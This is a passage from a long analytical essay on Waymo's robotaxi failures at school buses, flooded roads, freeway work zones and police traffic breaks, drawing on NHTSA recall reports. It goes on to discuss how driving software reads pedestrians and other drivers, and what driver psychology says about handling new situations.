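Neither Uber nor Cruise drove long enough after its crash to show whether its repair worked in a different situation. Waymo has kept driving after its mistakes, and it has had to explain several of them to NHTSA. A company that finds a safety defect in its vehicles must file a report describing the defect, the chronology and the remedy. Waymo can carry out a software recall without bringing cars to a garage, because it owns the whole fleet and sends it new software. The reports give the date each repair reached the cars, so readers can tell whether a later failure of the same kind happened after the repair.

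Three of Waymo's recall reports, filed between December 2025 and June 2026, concern school buses, flooded roads and freeway work zones. The diagnosis in each report is Waymo's own.

### School buses

American drivers must generally stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out, and wait until the lights go off and the arm retracts. In autumn 2025 some Waymos stopped correctly but drove on too early. Waymo gave the cause in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which covers 3,067 vehicles. Its software has a feature that keeps the car from blocking priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. The feature had caused no such trouble until a software release on 20 August changed how the car predicts what other road users intend to do. After that, a car waiting for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was blocking the bus or another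 priority vehicle, and drove on to clear the path.

The cars could recognise a school bus and had a rule for it, but they did not take into account that a bus with its stop arm out is staying put while children get on or off. A competent driver also tries not to block buses, but knows why this one has stopped and can see that waiting for it doesn't block it.

Two sensible rules conflicted, and a change to a third part of the software decided which one took priority, so the failure did not require an unusual road scene. A system with 100 such behaviours has 4,950 pairs that might conflict, and an update can disrupt any of them. These conflicts are a different kind of long tail from mattresses and funeral processions, because they arise inside the software and change with each release.

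Waymo's engineers found the problem in October while investigating a rise in the number of buses its cars were passing. On 30 October the company decided to release a fix ahead of schedule, and all the cars received it between 5 and 17 November. The fix prioritized staying stopped for the bus over keeping out of another vehicle's way.

Meanwhile the school district in Austin, Texas, had documented 19 cases of Waymo cars passing stopped school buses. In one, according to NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses*, the car went by moments after a student had crossed in front of it, while the student was still in the road. Schools in Atlanta recorded six more cases. Austin's school district asked Waymo to keep its cars off the streets while children travelled to and from school. In an email to Waymo, *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (Topka, 2025),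 NHTSA asked whether the company had done so and whether it had fixed the software. Waymo thought the software fixes were enough and declined to suspend service, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

A passing on 1 December, reported in CBT News' *Waymo issues software recall after 19 illegal school-bus passings in Texas*, is evidence that the repair failed, because Waymo had updated every car by then. Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems* reports that the district's lawyer complained that five of the 19 passings came after a 5 November letter in which Waymo had reassured the district about its updates. Those five are weaker evidence, because the correction only began to reach the cars that day and some or all of them may have involved the old software. School Transportation News reports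 that Austin lent Waymo seven buses for tests and afterwards saw two or three more violations.

On 9 November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query, an inquiry into whether a remedy worked, covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles. The agency said most of the incidents it knew of happened after November 2025, according to Khaleej Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026. That is encouraging, but schools were closed for much of the summer, and a violation leads to a citation only if someone catches it.

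The repair may have fixed the fault it targeted but left others. Waymo linked 12 citations to the conflict between the two rules, fewer than the 19 passings that Austin alone had documented. Some of the remaining passings may have had the same cause but drawn no citation, while others may have had a different cause. NHTSA's query is partly meant to find out, though the danger to a child crossing the road is the same whatever the cause.

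The NTSB is also investigating, after a car passed a school bus in Austin on 12 January 2026, and is examining similar incidents involving the district's buses. It has not determined a probable cause, so it is not yet known whether the software moved the car off by itself or a remote assistant wrongly cleared it to go. If a person made the mistake, the incident would be evidence less about the November correction than about relying on staff who see the bus through a camera.

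Human drivers often pass stopped school buses illegally. In a one-day count in 2019, about 131,000 American bus drivers reported about 95,000 illegal passings, or roughly 0.7 each. Waymo's safety board looked at human rates before it approved the recall, though the report gives no figures. The raw counts can't be compared directly because Waymos are a tiny part of the traffic. If Austin runs 300 buses and the 19 passings took place over 60 school days, human drivers would pass those buses about 220 times a day at the national rate, while Waymos did so about once every three days. Waymos would then pass buses at the same rate as human drivers if they made up one in 700 of the vehicles that met a stopped bus, and at a higher rate if they made up fewer.

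Even with the right share, the comparison would be only partly fair. A driver who speeds past a bus without noticing it is more dangerous than a car that stops, looks around with working sensors and creeps on. Waymo makes this point in its report, and none of the passings it describes led to a collision. But few people who had stopped for the lights would set off again out of courtesy to the bus driver.

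### Flooded roads

On 20 April 2026 an empty Waymo came to a flooded stretch of a 40 mph road. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that it might not be able to cross, slowed down and kept going. Engadget's *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes* places the incident in San Antonio. Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles because on faster roads they might slow down for such water but not stop.

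The sensors therefore mostly worked, but the software drew the wrong conclusion from what they detected. Slowing down is reasonable for a puddle but almost no help with deep or moving water, where the only safe choice is not to enter. Water a few inches deep can look like water deep enough to float a car, so the software had to act without knowing the depth, and it chose a compromise between driving through and stopping. A competent driver who can't tell how deep the water is stops before reaching it and looks for clues, such as a submerged kerb or a stranded car, or turns round.

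Waymo's report doesn't explain why the software kept going. The defect was limited to faster roads, which suggests that the danger of stopping in traffic may have counted against stopping. The crash near the Golden Gate Bridge, where a Waymo stopped in a freeway lane, showed that this danger is real.

On the day of the incident, Waymo used weather controls and map changes to narrow its operational design domain, excluding times and places with a higher risk of flooding on fast roads. It told NHTSA that it was still developing a final remedy. In a letter acknowledging the recall, the agency marked the remedy as not supplied and asked for an amended report.

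A restriction of this kind depends on people and software correctly predicting which roads may flood, rather than on the car judging the water in front of it. If the rain falls somewhere else, the car reaches the water with the same software as before. In May, Waymo paused service in Georgia and Texas because its cars were entering flooded streets, according to CBS News. These may have been slower streets, which the April restriction did not cover.

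People drive into floodwater too. By a long-standing public-health estimate, more than half of the Americans who drown in floods do so after someone drives into the water, so it is hard to argue that common sense reliably keeps drivers out. Many can see the water and know the danger, but they misjudge the depth or want to get home.

However, deaths are the wrong measure for comparing human drivers with Waymo. Around a hundred people die in American floods in a typical year, so if 50 or so die in vehicles, there is about one such death for every 60 billion miles driven. A fleet that has driven 271 million miles would probably have none, even if it handled water badly. The car in San Antonio was also empty. A fair test would compare how often people and Waymo's cars drive into the water when they reach similar flooded roads. A cautious fleet should beat people on that test, because a hurry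 to get home doesn't affect its decisions and its operator can hold every car back after the first mistake.

### Freeway work zones

The work-zone failures provide the best test of whether a repair carries over to new cases, because Waymo has repaired them more than once. The first failures were in Phoenix, where one car on 11 April and five more on 19 April drove past ramp-closure signs into planned construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had made operational changes meant to improve how the cars learned of closures and responded to them.

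On 18 May seven cars entered lanes with active construction in the San Francisco Bay Area, this time driving between cones that marked the closure of the next lane. The recall report attributes this to "inappropriately prioritizing the avoidance of other freeway hazards", failing to recognise the construction zone, or both. Waymo took its cars off freeways again the next day.

Some of the cars that failed that month were carrying passengers. CBS News interviewed Elliot Slade, who had been riding through San Francisco with his fiancée when their Waymo drove through a construction zone and police chased it. He recalled seeing signs, lights and police in the distance, and said the car sped up. It eventually left the highway and drove into a residential neighbourhood.

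A competent driver would have understood each scene without much thought. Drivers who see a sign that a ramp is closed take the next one. They also don't drive through gaps in a line of cones, because people may be working on the other side even if none are visible.

Waymo decided on a recall on 8 June. In the first version of NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), dated 17 June and covering 3,871 vehicles, it promised software improvements and extra procedures without much detail. The version that NHTSA received on 2 July describes the repair more fully:

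- The software recognises freeway construction zones better and gives them more weight relative to other hazards.
- The car slows down when it detects that it *may* be in a construction zone, and responds better to emergency vehicles there.
- Waymo's operations staff identify planned zones more reliably, and remote assistants can do more for a car that has entered one.

Much of this works even if the car does not understand the work zone. Slowing down when unsure gives the car more time, as it does a human driver, and the operational changes supply some of the missing knowledge through a list of closures or through staff. The repair therefore covered more than cones in one lane, and it had a fair chance of working on a layout that nobody had seen.

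| 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | Six cars pass ramp-closure signs in Phoenix |
| 18 May | Seven cars drive between cones in the Bay Area |
| 19 May | Waymo restricts freeway driving |
| 16 to 29 June | New software reaches the driverless fleet |
| 25 June | Waymo begins to resume freeway driving |
| Late July | Freeway rides return for the public |
| 1 October to 6 November | Eight entries into closed freeway lanes |
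| 9 November | Three more entries |
| 11 November | California bars driverless Waymos from its freeways |
| 19 November | Waymo files a new recall for closed freeway lanes |

The repair seemed to hold for a while. On 29 July, Holt (2026) reported in *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* that rides had returned. The entries listed in the later recall begin on 1 October, about nine weeks after that report and 14 weeks after Waymo began putting cars back on freeways. The best known came on 5 November, when three cars entered the closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, a Waymo tried to get past Highway Patrol cars that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280 in San Francisco.

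Waymo was slower to suspend freeway rides in November than in May. Three more of its cars entered closed lanes on 9 November, four days after Burlingame, but the company did not suspend rides until 11 November, the day of California's order. The order applies to Waymo's permits for carrying passengers and for driverless testing, according to *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026). California's DMV cited repeated incursions "despite a prior restriction and corrective actions" after 18 May (quoted in Popa, 2026, *California bans Waymo from freeways after work zone incursions*).

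Waymo extended the suspension to every market where it sold freeway rides, including Phoenix, Miami and Austin. Its cars kept driving on surface streets, and Kelety reports that freeway testing continued with trained staff behind the wheel. California will lift the order once Waymo provides evidence that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other road situations.

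The freeway suspension was still in force at the end of November. The new recall covers all 4,488 cars in the fleet, and Rivers (2026) reported on 30 November in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* that Waymo was still working on the remedy. For now, Waymo is handling the problem as it did floods, by keeping the cars away. Waymo blames "unusual circumstances" for the entries, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. That description is hard to accept for 11 entries in 40 days, unless it refers to the layout of each closure.

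Human drivers also end up in closed lanes, often with worse results. In recent surveys, about six in ten American highway contractors reported that at least one vehicle had crashed into one of their work zones in the past year. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the 11 autumn entries. But the surveys cover only crashes, and officials rarely count drivers who stray past cones without hitting anything. Comparing human crashes with Waymo entries would therefore be unfair to Waymo, and comparing only crashes would leave out most of what went wrong.

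A better comparison would use the same closure on the same night. Suppose 20,000 vehicles pass a set of cones while a crew is working, and one driver in a thousand goes between them. The crew could hardly work with 20 vehicles entering its lane that night, and most drivers plainly do much better than that. Only Waymo knows how many of its cars passed the Bay Area closures on 18 May, but if a few dozen did and seven went in, they did far worse than the people around them, whatever their record elsewhere.

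### Common sense, or priorities and perception

Sceptics can point to the work zones as a clear case of missing common sense. Someone who knows what a closure is for can recognise one from a ramp sign, cones, flashing lights or a worker with a flag, because each means that people are working ahead and traffic should keep out. Waymo's cars failed at ramp signs, then at cones, and then again at closures after a repair that was meant to cover both. The Next Web's *Waymo issues its sixth recall after robotaxis drove into highway construction zones* adds that construction zones are hardly rare, since American freeways have them every day. It argues that a service that could not reliably detect cones and closure signs was not ready for freeways.

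That last argument can also support the opposite conclusion. If work zones are common, the failure suggests too little preparation for an ordinary hazard more than an endless tail, and more examples should help. The same is true of school buses, which stop on the same streets every school day. However, the arrangement of signs, cones, vehicles and traffic around work zones and buses varies without limit.

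Waymo's explanations suggest that the faults lie in priorities and perception. The school-bus case supports this best. The software recognised that the cars had to stop, but a change in how it predicted what other vehicles would do made them leave. In the flood, the car detected the water but responded badly. In at least some of the Bay Area cases, the software prioritised another hazard over the cones. Phoenix was the only place where the cars simply failed to recognise what was in front of them.

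Correcting priorities is harder than it sounds, though. Many planners compare possible paths by adding up penalties. Suppose a planner gives a penalty of 50 for braking hard behind a stopped lorry and 30 for driving through a gap in a line of cones. The car goes through the cones. Engineers can raise the second penalty to 100, and the next car will brake. But if it is about to hit the lorry at full speed, with a penalty of 1,000, it will still go through. That may be the right choice if the lane beyond is empty and a terrible one if a crew is standing in it. The weight on the cones is a stand-in for the people who may be behind them, and no single value is right in both cases. (The numbers are invented, since Waymo doesn't publish how its planner weighs such things.)

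The two explanations overlap because much of what people mean by common sense is deciding which of two sensible rules should give way in a situation that nobody has listed. Engineers can settle each conflict once they have seen it, as they did for school buses, and a rule such as "never pass a stop arm" covers all the ordinary cases. No rule for closures is quite as simple, because crews and police sometimes wave traffic through a closed lane.

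The three mistakes are also alike in that the car kept moving when it should have waited or stayed out, whereas the crashes that Waymo's driving had contributed to came mostly from too much caution. Companies have good reason to teach their cars to keep moving, because people have complained about blocked streets. SlashGear's *California Bans Waymo From Freeways As Mishaps Stack Up* mentions reports that Waymo had made its cars drive more aggressively so that they would seem more confident. Nobody has shown that this caused any of the recalls. If it did play a part, a shift towards waiting would help in all three situations and in ones not yet seen, but the cars would block more streets.

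The counts can't yet show whether the June repair made closures safer. There were 13 entries in the 38 days from 11 April to 18 May, and 11 in the 40 days from 1 October to 9 November. The rates look similar, but Waymo restricted freeway driving during part of the spring and had added Miami and Austin to its freeway service by the autumn. Nobody outside the company knows how many closures the cars passed correctly in either period.

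The entries also came in groups, with five on one day in Phoenix, seven on one day in the Bay Area and three each on 5 and 9 November. Because the cars share their software, seven entries in a day may be little more evidence than one. The spring's 13 entries fell on only three dates. With so few separate failures, the record would look much the same whether the repair halved the risk or did nothing.

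Any evidence meant to satisfy California should account for this grouping. By the rule of three, Waymo's cars would have to pass about 30,000 closures without entering one for the company to be 95% confident that they enter fewer than one in 10,000. If all those passes were at the same 100 sites, they would be strong evidence about those sites but much weaker evidence about new ones. Passing 100 different layouts without a failure is compatible with failing at up to 3% of new layouts. To show that a repair works at new sites, Waymo would have to report its results by site and include kinds of closure that it had held out of training.

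## Reading police, pedestrians and other drivers

On 6 November 2026, the day after three Waymos drove into the closure near Burlingame, another Waymo tried to pass Highway Patrol officers who were running a traffic break on northbound Interstate 280 in San Francisco. In a traffic break, patrol cars weave slowly across the lanes to hold traffic back while someone clears a hazard ahead. According to Potter, in *A Waymo Robotaxi Tried To Pass Police Cars. It Didn't Go Well*, the hazard was debris. The Waymo edged towards an opening near the patrol cars and hesitated. An officer swerved into the gap, and the Waymo moved back into line.

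The Highway Patrol confirmed that several officers had used their cars to stop the Waymo from passing. Jalopnik's *Waymo Encounters Police Blockade And Speeds Right By* reports that workers were standing on the freeway ahead, which would make the attempt more dangerous than if there were only debris. The video had 3.3 million views within days, but it is poor evidence of the Waymo's speed, because Richman's *San Francisco Waymo Tries to Pass CHP Cars Holding Back Freeway Traffic* notes that one repost labels its footage as sped up.

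A person needs very little knowledge to see that overtaking is wrong here. The patrol cars are driving slowly on purpose, and the road ahead of them is empty because they are keeping it empty. Any gap beside them is just a space they aren't blocking at that moment. Even a visitor who had never seen a traffic break would notice that all the other drivers, however impatient, were staying behind the two patrol cars, and would do the same.

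Waymo has not explained what its car did. It looks as if the software detected slow vehicles with a gap beside them, which is usually a good reason to change lanes. The officers stopped the car by getting in its way, which works on any car that avoids collisions, even if its software can't tell a police car from a slow lorry. When Waymo opened its freeway service in 2025, it said it had developed freeway protocols with law enforcement (Jacobs, *Waymo expands robotaxi service to freeways across San Francisco, LA, and Phoenix*). The Highway Patrol said it had no contact with the company about this incident, before or after. California's DMV cited the incident alongside Burlingame when it announced its freeway order.

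### What a driver has to read

Dealing with other people on the road takes several abilities, and a car can have some without the others.

- Recognising a gesture or a role. A driver has to see that a raised palm means stop, or that a patrol car is blocking the road and not just using it. When the Highway Patrol chased Elliot Slade's Waymo in May, he heard shouts of "Stop Waymo", according to ABC7's *California passenger stuck inside self-driving Waymo car through construction zone*. A human driver would have known who was shouting, and at whom.
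- Inferring intent. A driver judges from small movements what someone is about to do, such as whether a woman at the kerb is going to cross or is waiting for a lift.
- Signalling one's own intent. Drivers do this mostly through how they move. The Waymo on I-280 had its indicator on at one point, according to an ABC7 post reprinted in Сега's *Waymo спря безпилотните таксита след инциденти* (2026). That is the correct signal for a lane change, but it was no use with officers who were there to prevent one.
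- Knowing when a rule is suspended. An officer's hand overrides a green light. In a clip described in BroBible's *California Driver Films Waymo Trying To Make A Left Turn*, a Waymo with a green turn light moves slowly into oncoming traffic that police appear to be directing by hand.

A grass fire on 30 August 2025 severely tested the last of these abilities. *Officer steers wayward Waymo to safety after highway fire* (The Almanac, 2025) reports that the fire closed I-280 in both directions near Woodside, and officers escorted stranded southbound drivers the wrong way along the freeway to an exit. A Waymo among them tried to drive on the shoulder, then had to reverse because other cars were using the shoulder to get out. An officer eventually took over the car and steered it off the freeway. The human drivers needed only an officer's instruction to break the usual rule against driving the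 wrong way.

### What video of automated cars shows

Barry Brown, a professor of human–computer interaction at Stockholm University, has studied such encounters for years with colleagues, analysing traffic video almost frame by frame. He and Eric Laurier began with public videos of Tesla's Autopilot and Google's self-driving car. *The Trouble with Autopilots* (2017) examines how other drivers interpret these cars' movements.

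A larger study followed in 2023, with Mathias Broth and Erik Vinkhuyzen. The researchers analysed 18 hours of footage from 70 YouTube videos, mostly filmed by enthusiasts in the back seat, and found that the cars had particular trouble with yielding. The University of Copenhagen's *Self-driving cars lack social intelligence in traffic* (2023) describes one of the clips. A family of four stands at the kerb of a residential street with no crossing. The car slows down and the two adults wave it on, but it stops beside them and stays there for 11 seconds. The family takes this as an offer and starts to cross, but then the car moves off. They jump back on to the pavement, and the passenger rolls down the window to apologise for the car.

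Each of the car's moves makes some sense on its own. Slowing for people at a kerb is careful, and moving off after nobody has crossed for 11 seconds is reasonable. But the adults had already declined the chance to cross, and the car gave it to them again by stopping. The family expected a stopped car to stay stopped, while the software presumably treated stopping as a pause until the path looked clear.

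Brown and his colleagues studied video of ordinary traffic in India, Spain, France, Chile and the United States and identified five elements that drivers combine to make themselves understood: gaps, speed, position, indicating and stopping. Drivers use them to make or accept an offer, show urgency or ask for room. Brown (2024) reports in *Driverless cars can cause chaos on roads* that the automated cars in his recordings most often responded to anything unusual by halting, even when the cause was a slightly misplaced traffic cone or another driver who was slow to enter a four-way stop. Hannah Pelikan of Linköping University, who filmed self-driving shuttle buses while riding in them, argues that traffic has no "time-out mode". People read a halt as a message, so a car can't opt out by halting.

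Self-driving cars also have trouble with timing. In Stockholm University's *Timing challenge for self-driving cars* (2026), Brown describes cars that wait too long at a four-way stop, start at the same moment as someone else, and then stop again. Other drivers can't tell whether the car is going.

These studies explain well how encounters go wrong, but they can't show how often. Eighteen hours of driving is perhaps a few hundred miles, and people are more likely to post a ride in which something odd happened. The 2023 footage is also old for this technology. But four-way stops are very ordinary, so trouble there can't be attributed to the long tail.

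### Fire crews and police lines

A driverless car's hesitation matters more when a fire engine is behind it. In January 2023, a resident posted a video of six Cruise cars stopped for 20 minutes at a San Francisco junction, two of them on the wrong side of the road, according to Fortune's *Waymo and Cruise ditched safety drivers* (2023). By that August, the city's fire department had logged about 55 cases that year of driverless cars getting in the way of its crews.

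That count is not a failure rate, because nobody recorded how many emergency scenes the cars passed without trouble. Human drivers block fire engines too, but crews can clear them more quickly. A firefighter can shout at a confused motorist, who will at least try to move. With an empty car, the crew has to reach the company or wait for the software, and crash statistics don't record these delays.

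In some more recent incidents, the car instead drove on when it should have held back. In December 2025 a Waymo drove through a stand-off in Los Angeles where police were holding a suspect at gunpoint, according to Police1's *Driverless Waymo tries to pass CHP traffic break*. The I-280 incident was similar.

A self-driving car that misreads a parked police car may stop when there is room to pass or drive through a roadblock. Suppose the software meets 100 police cars parked at an angle, of which 50 are blocking the road and 50 have left room to pass, and it reads 40 of each correctly. If the car acts on those readings, it will drive through 10 roadblocks and obstruct traffic 10 times. Engineers can make the car more cautious to reduce the first error or less cautious to reduce the second, but either change makes the other error more common. To reduce both at once, the software has to get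 better at reading what the police are doing.

### When a car always gives way

In *Pedestrians, Autonomous Vehicles, and Cities* (2018), urban planning researcher Adam Millard-Ball asked what would happen if cars read pedestrians perfectly and always gave way. He treated a crossing as a game of chicken, in which each side does best if the other backs down and both lose badly if neither does. The table shows a version with invented payoffs, where one unit is the value of a few seconds saved.

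| | Car gives way | Car keeps going |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian steps out | Pedestrian +1, car −1 | Pedestrian −10,000, car −5,000 |
| Pedestrian waits | Pedestrian 0, car −1 | Pedestrian 0, car 0 |

The pedestrian steps out if the gain from crossing is greater than the expected harm, which is the chance that the car will keep going multiplied by the harm of a collision. If that harm is 10,000 times the gain, the chance must be below 1 in 10,000. If one driver in 1,000 is drunk or looking at a phone, the expected harm is 10 times the gain, so the pedestrian waits. If a car's software fails only once in a million times, the expected harm is one hundredth of the gain, so the pedestrian walks.

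This game has two stable outcomes. Either the pedestrian crosses and the car yields, or the pedestrian waits and the car goes. Human drivers can sustain the second because pedestrians can't be sure they will stop. A company that programs its cars always to stop gives up that outcome. Millard-Ball concluded that pedestrians would be able to cross with impunity. He thought this might favour neighbourhoods built around walking, but would also slow the cars in cities and so make people less keen to use them.

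The argument holds under its assumptions, but real crossings differ from the game in important ways. A car traveling at 25 miles per hour needs about 30 feet to stop even with hard braking, so stepping out right in front of one is dangerous even if its software always tries to yield. Pedestrians also don't have to decide all at once, since they can put a foot on the road and step back if the car keeps coming.

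The Washington Post columnist Geoffrey Fowler tested whether Waymos would stop for him by stepping into a marked crosswalk on his street in San Francisco. He recorded more than a dozen that did not, according to Ionescu (2024), in *Waymo Robotaxis Often Fail to Stop for Pedestrians*. Waymo admitted no violation but acknowledged an "opportunity for continued improvement", as quoted in Slashdot's *Should Waymo Robotaxis Always Stop for Pedestrians in Crosswalks?*. Some of Fowler's friends found the cars too careful on quiet streets, and others found them too aggressive around schools.

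His experience contradicts the assumption that a driverless car always yields. A Waymo was likely to drive on past him but very unlikely to hit him, because the software could detect that he was standing still. A car that drives on when this is safe and brakes when it isn't can, without endangering people, discourage them from stepping out. It may still be breaking the law at a marked crosswalk, where drivers have to yield.

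People do take advantage of the cars' caution, but so far they have done so more for protest or sport than to save time. In 2023, activists in San Francisco found that they could immobilise a robotaxi by putting a traffic cone on its bonnet. In Santa Monica, residents who objected to two Waymo charging stations used tactics including "Stacking the Waymos", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Can driverless cars get tickets?* (2025). ABC7 News' *Waymo pulled over by San Bruno police for making illegal U-turn* mentions a video of people climbing on stalled Waymos. Nobody seems to have measured whether ordinary pedestrians cross more freely in front of driverless cars, as Millard-Ball predicts.

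The Wall Street Journal's *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (2025) reports that Waymo's cars have become more assertive. A San Francisco resident told the paper that she doesn't want to sit behind a Waymo making a complete stop on an empty street, but doesn't entirely trust the cars to judge the risk. Waymo says its cars are designed to stop fully. The Pixel Envy blog post *Waymo Data Indicates Dramatic Safety Improvements Over Human Drivers* objects to "confidently assertive" driving, arguing that caution and deference are a likely reason for the company's good record.

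That worry is fair, but the crash figures so far don't support it. Waymo's advantage over human drivers in injury crashes did not shrink in the first half of 2026. Being assertive at a four-way stop probably reduces safety only a little, as long as the car still brakes for anyone in its way. But people who meet these cars every day will learn that they always brake, and creeping forward will then stop working as a threat. A car can make stepping out uncomfortable without making it dangerous, for instance by stopping rather close. *Unfreezing autonomous vehicles with game theory, proxemics, and trust*, by Camara and Fox, combines game theory with proxemics, the study of personal space, to deal with cars that freeze around people.

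### How software forecasts other people

Driving software has to forecast where everyone nearby will be over the next few seconds. The simplest method forecasts each road user separately, and it goes wrong when people respond to one another. Suppose two cars reach a four-way stop together, and in past recordings each went first half the time. Separate forecasts give each car a 50% chance of going now. Treating those chances as independent implies a 25% chance that both go and a 25% chance that neither does, although the recordings contain hardly any cases of either.

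A joint forecast covers both cars at once. It gives each car a 50% chance of going first, with almost no chance of a collision. This is much better, but it still isn't enough to choose a move, because the car's own move affects what the other driver does. For that, the software needs a conditional forecast, which estimates what the other driver will do if the car creeps forward and if it waits. The planner can then compare the two.

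*Bayesian Persuasive Driving* (2018) took this further in simulation, by choosing the car's movements partly for their effect on what other drivers believe. The simulated drivers were either "nice" or "tough". When a nice driver wanted to merge in front, the car sped up to show that it would not yield, but when a tough driver did, it slowed down to show that it would. At an intersection it went ahead of the nice driver and behind the tough one. The result shows that a car can negotiate sensibly using a very simple model of the other driver, but the simulation included only two types of driver.

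Conditional forecasts learned from recordings can overestimate how readily other drivers will give way. Suppose the recordings contain 200 cases in which a driver pulled out in front of another car, and the other car slowed down in 190 of them. A network may learn that pulling out makes people slow down 95% of the time. But many of those drivers pulled out because the other driver had already eased off or nodded through the windscreen. The software can learn the difference if it can detect the easing off, but it probably can't detect the nod. A car that relied on the 95% figure would therefore sometimes pull out in front of someone who had no intention of letting it in.

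A forecast of people's paths also leaves out their reasons. On I-280, software could have predicted the patrol cars' weaving quite accurately a few seconds ahead without identifying its purpose. Most drivers let a faster car pass, so a forecast learned from them would predict that the patrol car would too. The officer did the opposite, because the weaving was meant to keep cars from passing.

### Is negotiation a skill or an understanding of minds?

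The argument that software can learn to negotiate from data starts with how common negotiation is. Two drivers meet at a four-way stop far more often than once every 100 million miles, so researchers can record as many examples as they like. Matthew Johnson-Roberson's team at the University of Michigan parked a car fitted with lidar and cameras near an intersection and used the recordings to train a network that predicts how pedestrians move, according to Popular Science's *How self-driving cars can predict the way pedestrians move*. Much of what Brown complains of is timing, which a network can learn. Waymo's crash record is also strongest at intersections, so even if its cars are awkward there, they rarely hurt anyone.

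Some of the skill emerges without human examples. In self-play, copies of one network drive against each other in simulation and learn by trial and error. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026) tested such a network on a map of the Estonian city of Tartu. The network had no explicit reward for yielding at stop lines, yet its cars had no collisions in the stop-line tests. When a pedestrian was on a crosswalk, it drove over the crosswalk behind them in 71% of cases. It had learned to avoid people but not the custom of waiting until they are across.

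The opposing view is that such skills fail when the meaning of a movement depends on why someone is making it. Brown says software classifies every human shape as a pedestrian, whereas a driver recognises someone marching in a demonstration or running for a bus. He argues that people in a totally new situation use judgement rather than just repeating what they did in the most similar one they remember. *A Survey of Reasoning in Autonomous Driving Systems* (Yu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) puts social understanding at the top of its three levels of driving, above steering and braking and reacting to nearby vehicles. It calls social understanding the critical and "largely unaddressed" barrier to Level 4 and beyond.

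That is too strong, since Level 4 taxis are already in service. In their best-known example, a ball rolling into the road is a sign that a child may follow, but a network could also learn this as a simple association. They concede in a footnote that reasoning about intentions can be either an improved kind of prediction or, in harder negotiations, something closer to social understanding.

The better argument for understanding is that one piece of knowledge covers many situations, including ones nobody has listed. A person who knows that police officers sometimes take charge of a road to keep people safe can work out when to stay behind a weaving patrol car, follow an escort the wrong way down a freeway or ignore a green light. A system without that knowledge has to learn each case as a separate pattern, and the November incident suggests that Waymo's system had not learned one of them well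 enough.

Still, software can represent a purpose without having anything like a human mind. The simulated car that sorted drivers into nice and tough was already inferring a hidden trait. Engineers could add "wants everyone to stay behind" to the list of purposes a patrol car might have, train on a few hundred traffic breaks, and probably prevent another incident like the one on I-280. But the same problem would arise with any purpose not on the list. A farmer who parks a tractor across a lane so that cattle can cross has the same purpose as the officers, but no uniform or flashing lights. Most drivers would wait. If a car trained only on traffic breaks also waited because its software inferred what the farmer wanted, that would be good evidence that it had learned more than what a patrol car looks like. Some vision-language models may be able to make that inference.

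## How people drive through situations they have not met before

Sceptics tend to assume that a driver who waits for the farmer's cattle has reasoned out what is happening. *Drive Like a Human* (Fu, Li and colleagues, 2023) states the assumption strongly, claiming that in rare cases "humans always can solve them with skill and ease". In the paper's example, a pickup truck carries traffic cones through a junction, and a person knows the cones are cargo. Engineers can teach a car to ignore cones on trucks, but the car may then also ignore cones on the ground that close a lane.

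They then test a language model, but not people, on such scenes. Psychologists have studied drivers for decades, and their results only partly support the assumption.

### What drivers do without thinking

In 1985, the Dutch psychologist John Michon divided driving into three levels (described in Salvucci, 2006). At the operational level, the driver works the wheel and pedals to keep the car stable, in fractions of a second. At the tactical level, the driver deals with the surroundings and other traffic over a few seconds, for instance by choosing a gap. At the strategic level, the driver plans the trip, which can take minutes.

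Michon's levels describe the task. The Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen described in 1983 how people control what they do:

- Skill-based behaviour runs smoothly without conscious control, like riding a bicycle. People usually can't explain how they do it.
- In rule-based behaviour, a person recognises a familiar situation and applies a stored rule, which they can usually put into words.
- Knowledge-based behaviour begins when no stored rule fits. The person works out a goal, considers different plans and tests them, either by trial and error or in their head.

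A commuter makes the strategic choice of which road to take home by habit, while a learner has to think about the clutch. Samuel Charlton and Nicola Starkey had people drive the same simulated road repeatedly over several weeks. The drivers' speed and steering became steadier, and driving took less conscious attention. Many motorists have experienced this when they arrive home with no memory of the last few miles.

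Only knowledge-based behaviour is general reasoning, and drivers need it less often than it seems. Rasmussen distinguishes a sign, which triggers a known action, from a symbol, which a person can reason with. Most drivers treat a row of cones as a sign meaning "keep out", which they have obeyed hundreds of times. A driver who thinks of the cones as representing the people working behind them can also decide what to do when the wind has scattered half the cones. Both drivers do the same thing at an ordinary closure, so correct behaviour there doesn't show that a driver has reasoned.

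Michon also thought that people drive largely by rules, and in *Explanatory Pitfalls and Rule-Based Driver Models* (1989) he called rule-based models the most promising route to a better theory of driver behaviour. A driver's rules can conflict, as the rules in Waymo's software did at school buses. For example, a tired Dutch driver who has spent the evening with English friends and finds the car parked on the left may set off on the wrong side of the road.

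People also find it hard to switch from rules to reasoning, even when they have time. Rasmussen quotes the operators of the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, who testified to Congress after the 1979 accident. They had been trying to work out which of several procedures applied, but nobody had written one for what was happening. A valve stayed open for more than two hours while they searched. These trained operators did not solve a rare case with skill and ease, though a control room full of misleading gauges is harder to interpret than a street.

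In *Ecological Interface Design*, Vicente and Rasmussen made it a principle that a display should not force someone to think at a higher level than the task demands. Road authorities do much the same when they put a yellow arrow at every turn of a diversion, and human drivers get through most diversions because someone has already worked out the route for them.

### How little time a conflict allows

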